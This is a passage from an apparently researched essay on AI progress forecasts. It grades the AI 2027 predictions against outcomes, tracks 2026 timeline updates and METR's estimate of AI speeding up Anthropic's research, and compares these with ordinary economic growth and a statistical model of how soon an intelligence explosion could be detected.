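| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% by then and 81% by the end of the year | Late |
| An AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much as of October 2025 | A few months late |
| AI agents appear as unreliable personal assistants in mid-2025 | OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, and few people used it | On time |
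| $18 billion in annualised revenue at the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| $38 billion in annualised revenue at the leading company in September 2026 | About $65 billion at Anthropic | Early |
| Continued growth in the largest training run | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's by February 2026 | Had not happened when graded |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | | Not yet due |

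At 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of over the course of 2027. Even with that delay, AI 2027 would be more accurate than most forecasts from early 2025.

The group also maintains the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, in large part because new data from METR implied that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

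Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives medians of January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland put a 10% chance on a date before June 2027 and another 10% on one after October 2070. The three forecasters used the same model and data, but their medians differ by more than two years.

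The largest revision came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

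They support the new forecast with several methods, whose central dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them start from figures METR or Anthropic produced. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3, in which case AI's part in it would be about 1.2. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations. If a model gave a measured result less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, but the measurement should also be checked.

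### Ordinary economic growth

The economy shows no comparable acceleration. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25 (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Output per hour of work rose 2.1% over a year, at the low end of its range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

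Growth of 4.3% a year is high for a rich country, but at that pace output takes about 16 years to double. Christiano's four-year doubling would require world output to grow 19% a year. Part of the American growth came from investment in data centres and equipment for AI. That spending reflects how much companies expect from AI, and it would raise output for a while even if they were wrong.

Output per hour is a better measure of AI's effect on ordinary work, and its 2.1% growth is unremarkable. That is a reason to doubt that AI has already transformed most jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about AI research, because the companies that do this research are a tiny part of the economy. Todd counts $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about a third of one percent of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. If their research became twice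 as productive, national statistics would hardly change until other businesses used the results.

Those statistics would look much the same in late 2026 whether AI research was about to accelerate or stall. Most forecasters, including Todd and those who expected rapid technical progress, expected no large effect on output or employment by now. So observing daily life isn't enough to answer Ramez Naam's question about where the explosion is.

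If economic growth stays ordinary while AI takes over AI research, the evidence will begin to favour Yudkowsky's forecast about the economy over Christiano's. Ordinary growth would not count for Yudkowsky's forecast if AI research had stalled, because the stall would be enough to explain it.

### How soon an observer could tell

Measuring AI progress directly is more promising, but early acceleration is hard to recognise. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long recognising it would take under ideal conditions. The paper treats progress as a series of separate ideas that arrive after random waits, each improving software by the same percentage. The average wait stays the same in steady exponential growth and gets shorter with every idea in an explosion.

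Their example uses Chan and colleagues' central value for the returns to research effort, about 1.39, and has software at first doubling about every 4.5 months. If each idea improves software by 1%, about 15 ideas arrive in the first month. Each one raises the rate of new ideas by only 0.39%, which is too little to notice when the waits between ideas vary randomly. An observer who accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction needs to see 130 ideas to tell whether progress is accelerating, which takes about 6.6 months. By then ideas arrive about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, and on average ten months remain before growth in the model becomes infinite.

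For small ideas, the number that an observer needs is roughly

n = 3.2 ÷ ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the logarithm of the factor by which each idea raises the rate, here 0.0039. The formula gives 129, close to the exact answer. It also shows that fewer, bigger ideas make detection later. If each idea doubles the quality of software, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months to arrive. Progress is then already more than ten times as fast as at the start, and less than two months remain on average.

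Real observers have a harder task than the calculation describes. It assumes that they see every idea as it arrives, know the original rate and how strong an acceleration to look for, and know that it would have begun at the start of the record. Li and colleagues stress that their dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The public mostly sees finished models, a few at a time, which is closer to the case of big ideas. Staff at an AI company can see many of the small improvements, so they could notice an acceleration months before anyone else.

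Even a clear detection would leave the timing uncertain. In the example with doubling-sized ideas, growth becomes infinite after 19 months on average, but the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months. Uncertainty about r, the returns to research, widens the range much more. Li and colleagues took one published interval for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, and found about a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years.

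Data from the models of 2026 can support different explanations. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction already felt much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But METR had so few long tasks that its 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

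When Claude Mythos Preview did better still, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several possible causes. The model might simply have been about five times larger, AI might have been learning general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks, or AI might have tripled the pace of Anthropic's research. Todd thought the last explanation was less likely than the model's size but couldn't rule it out. Lorica reports that METR now attributes most of the current speed-up to AI but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

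Epoch AI tested whether AI ability has improved steadily or at an accelerating rate by fitting different curves to past data and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of its four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the arrival of reasoning models could explain the speedup.

Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the earlier pace with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One doubling can't show whether the acceleration compounds. If the pace in late 2027 is still about twice the earlier one, AI will have given research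 a large one-off boost. If the pace has doubled again by then, and faster growth in compute and staff doesn't explain it, the case for an explosion will be much stronger.
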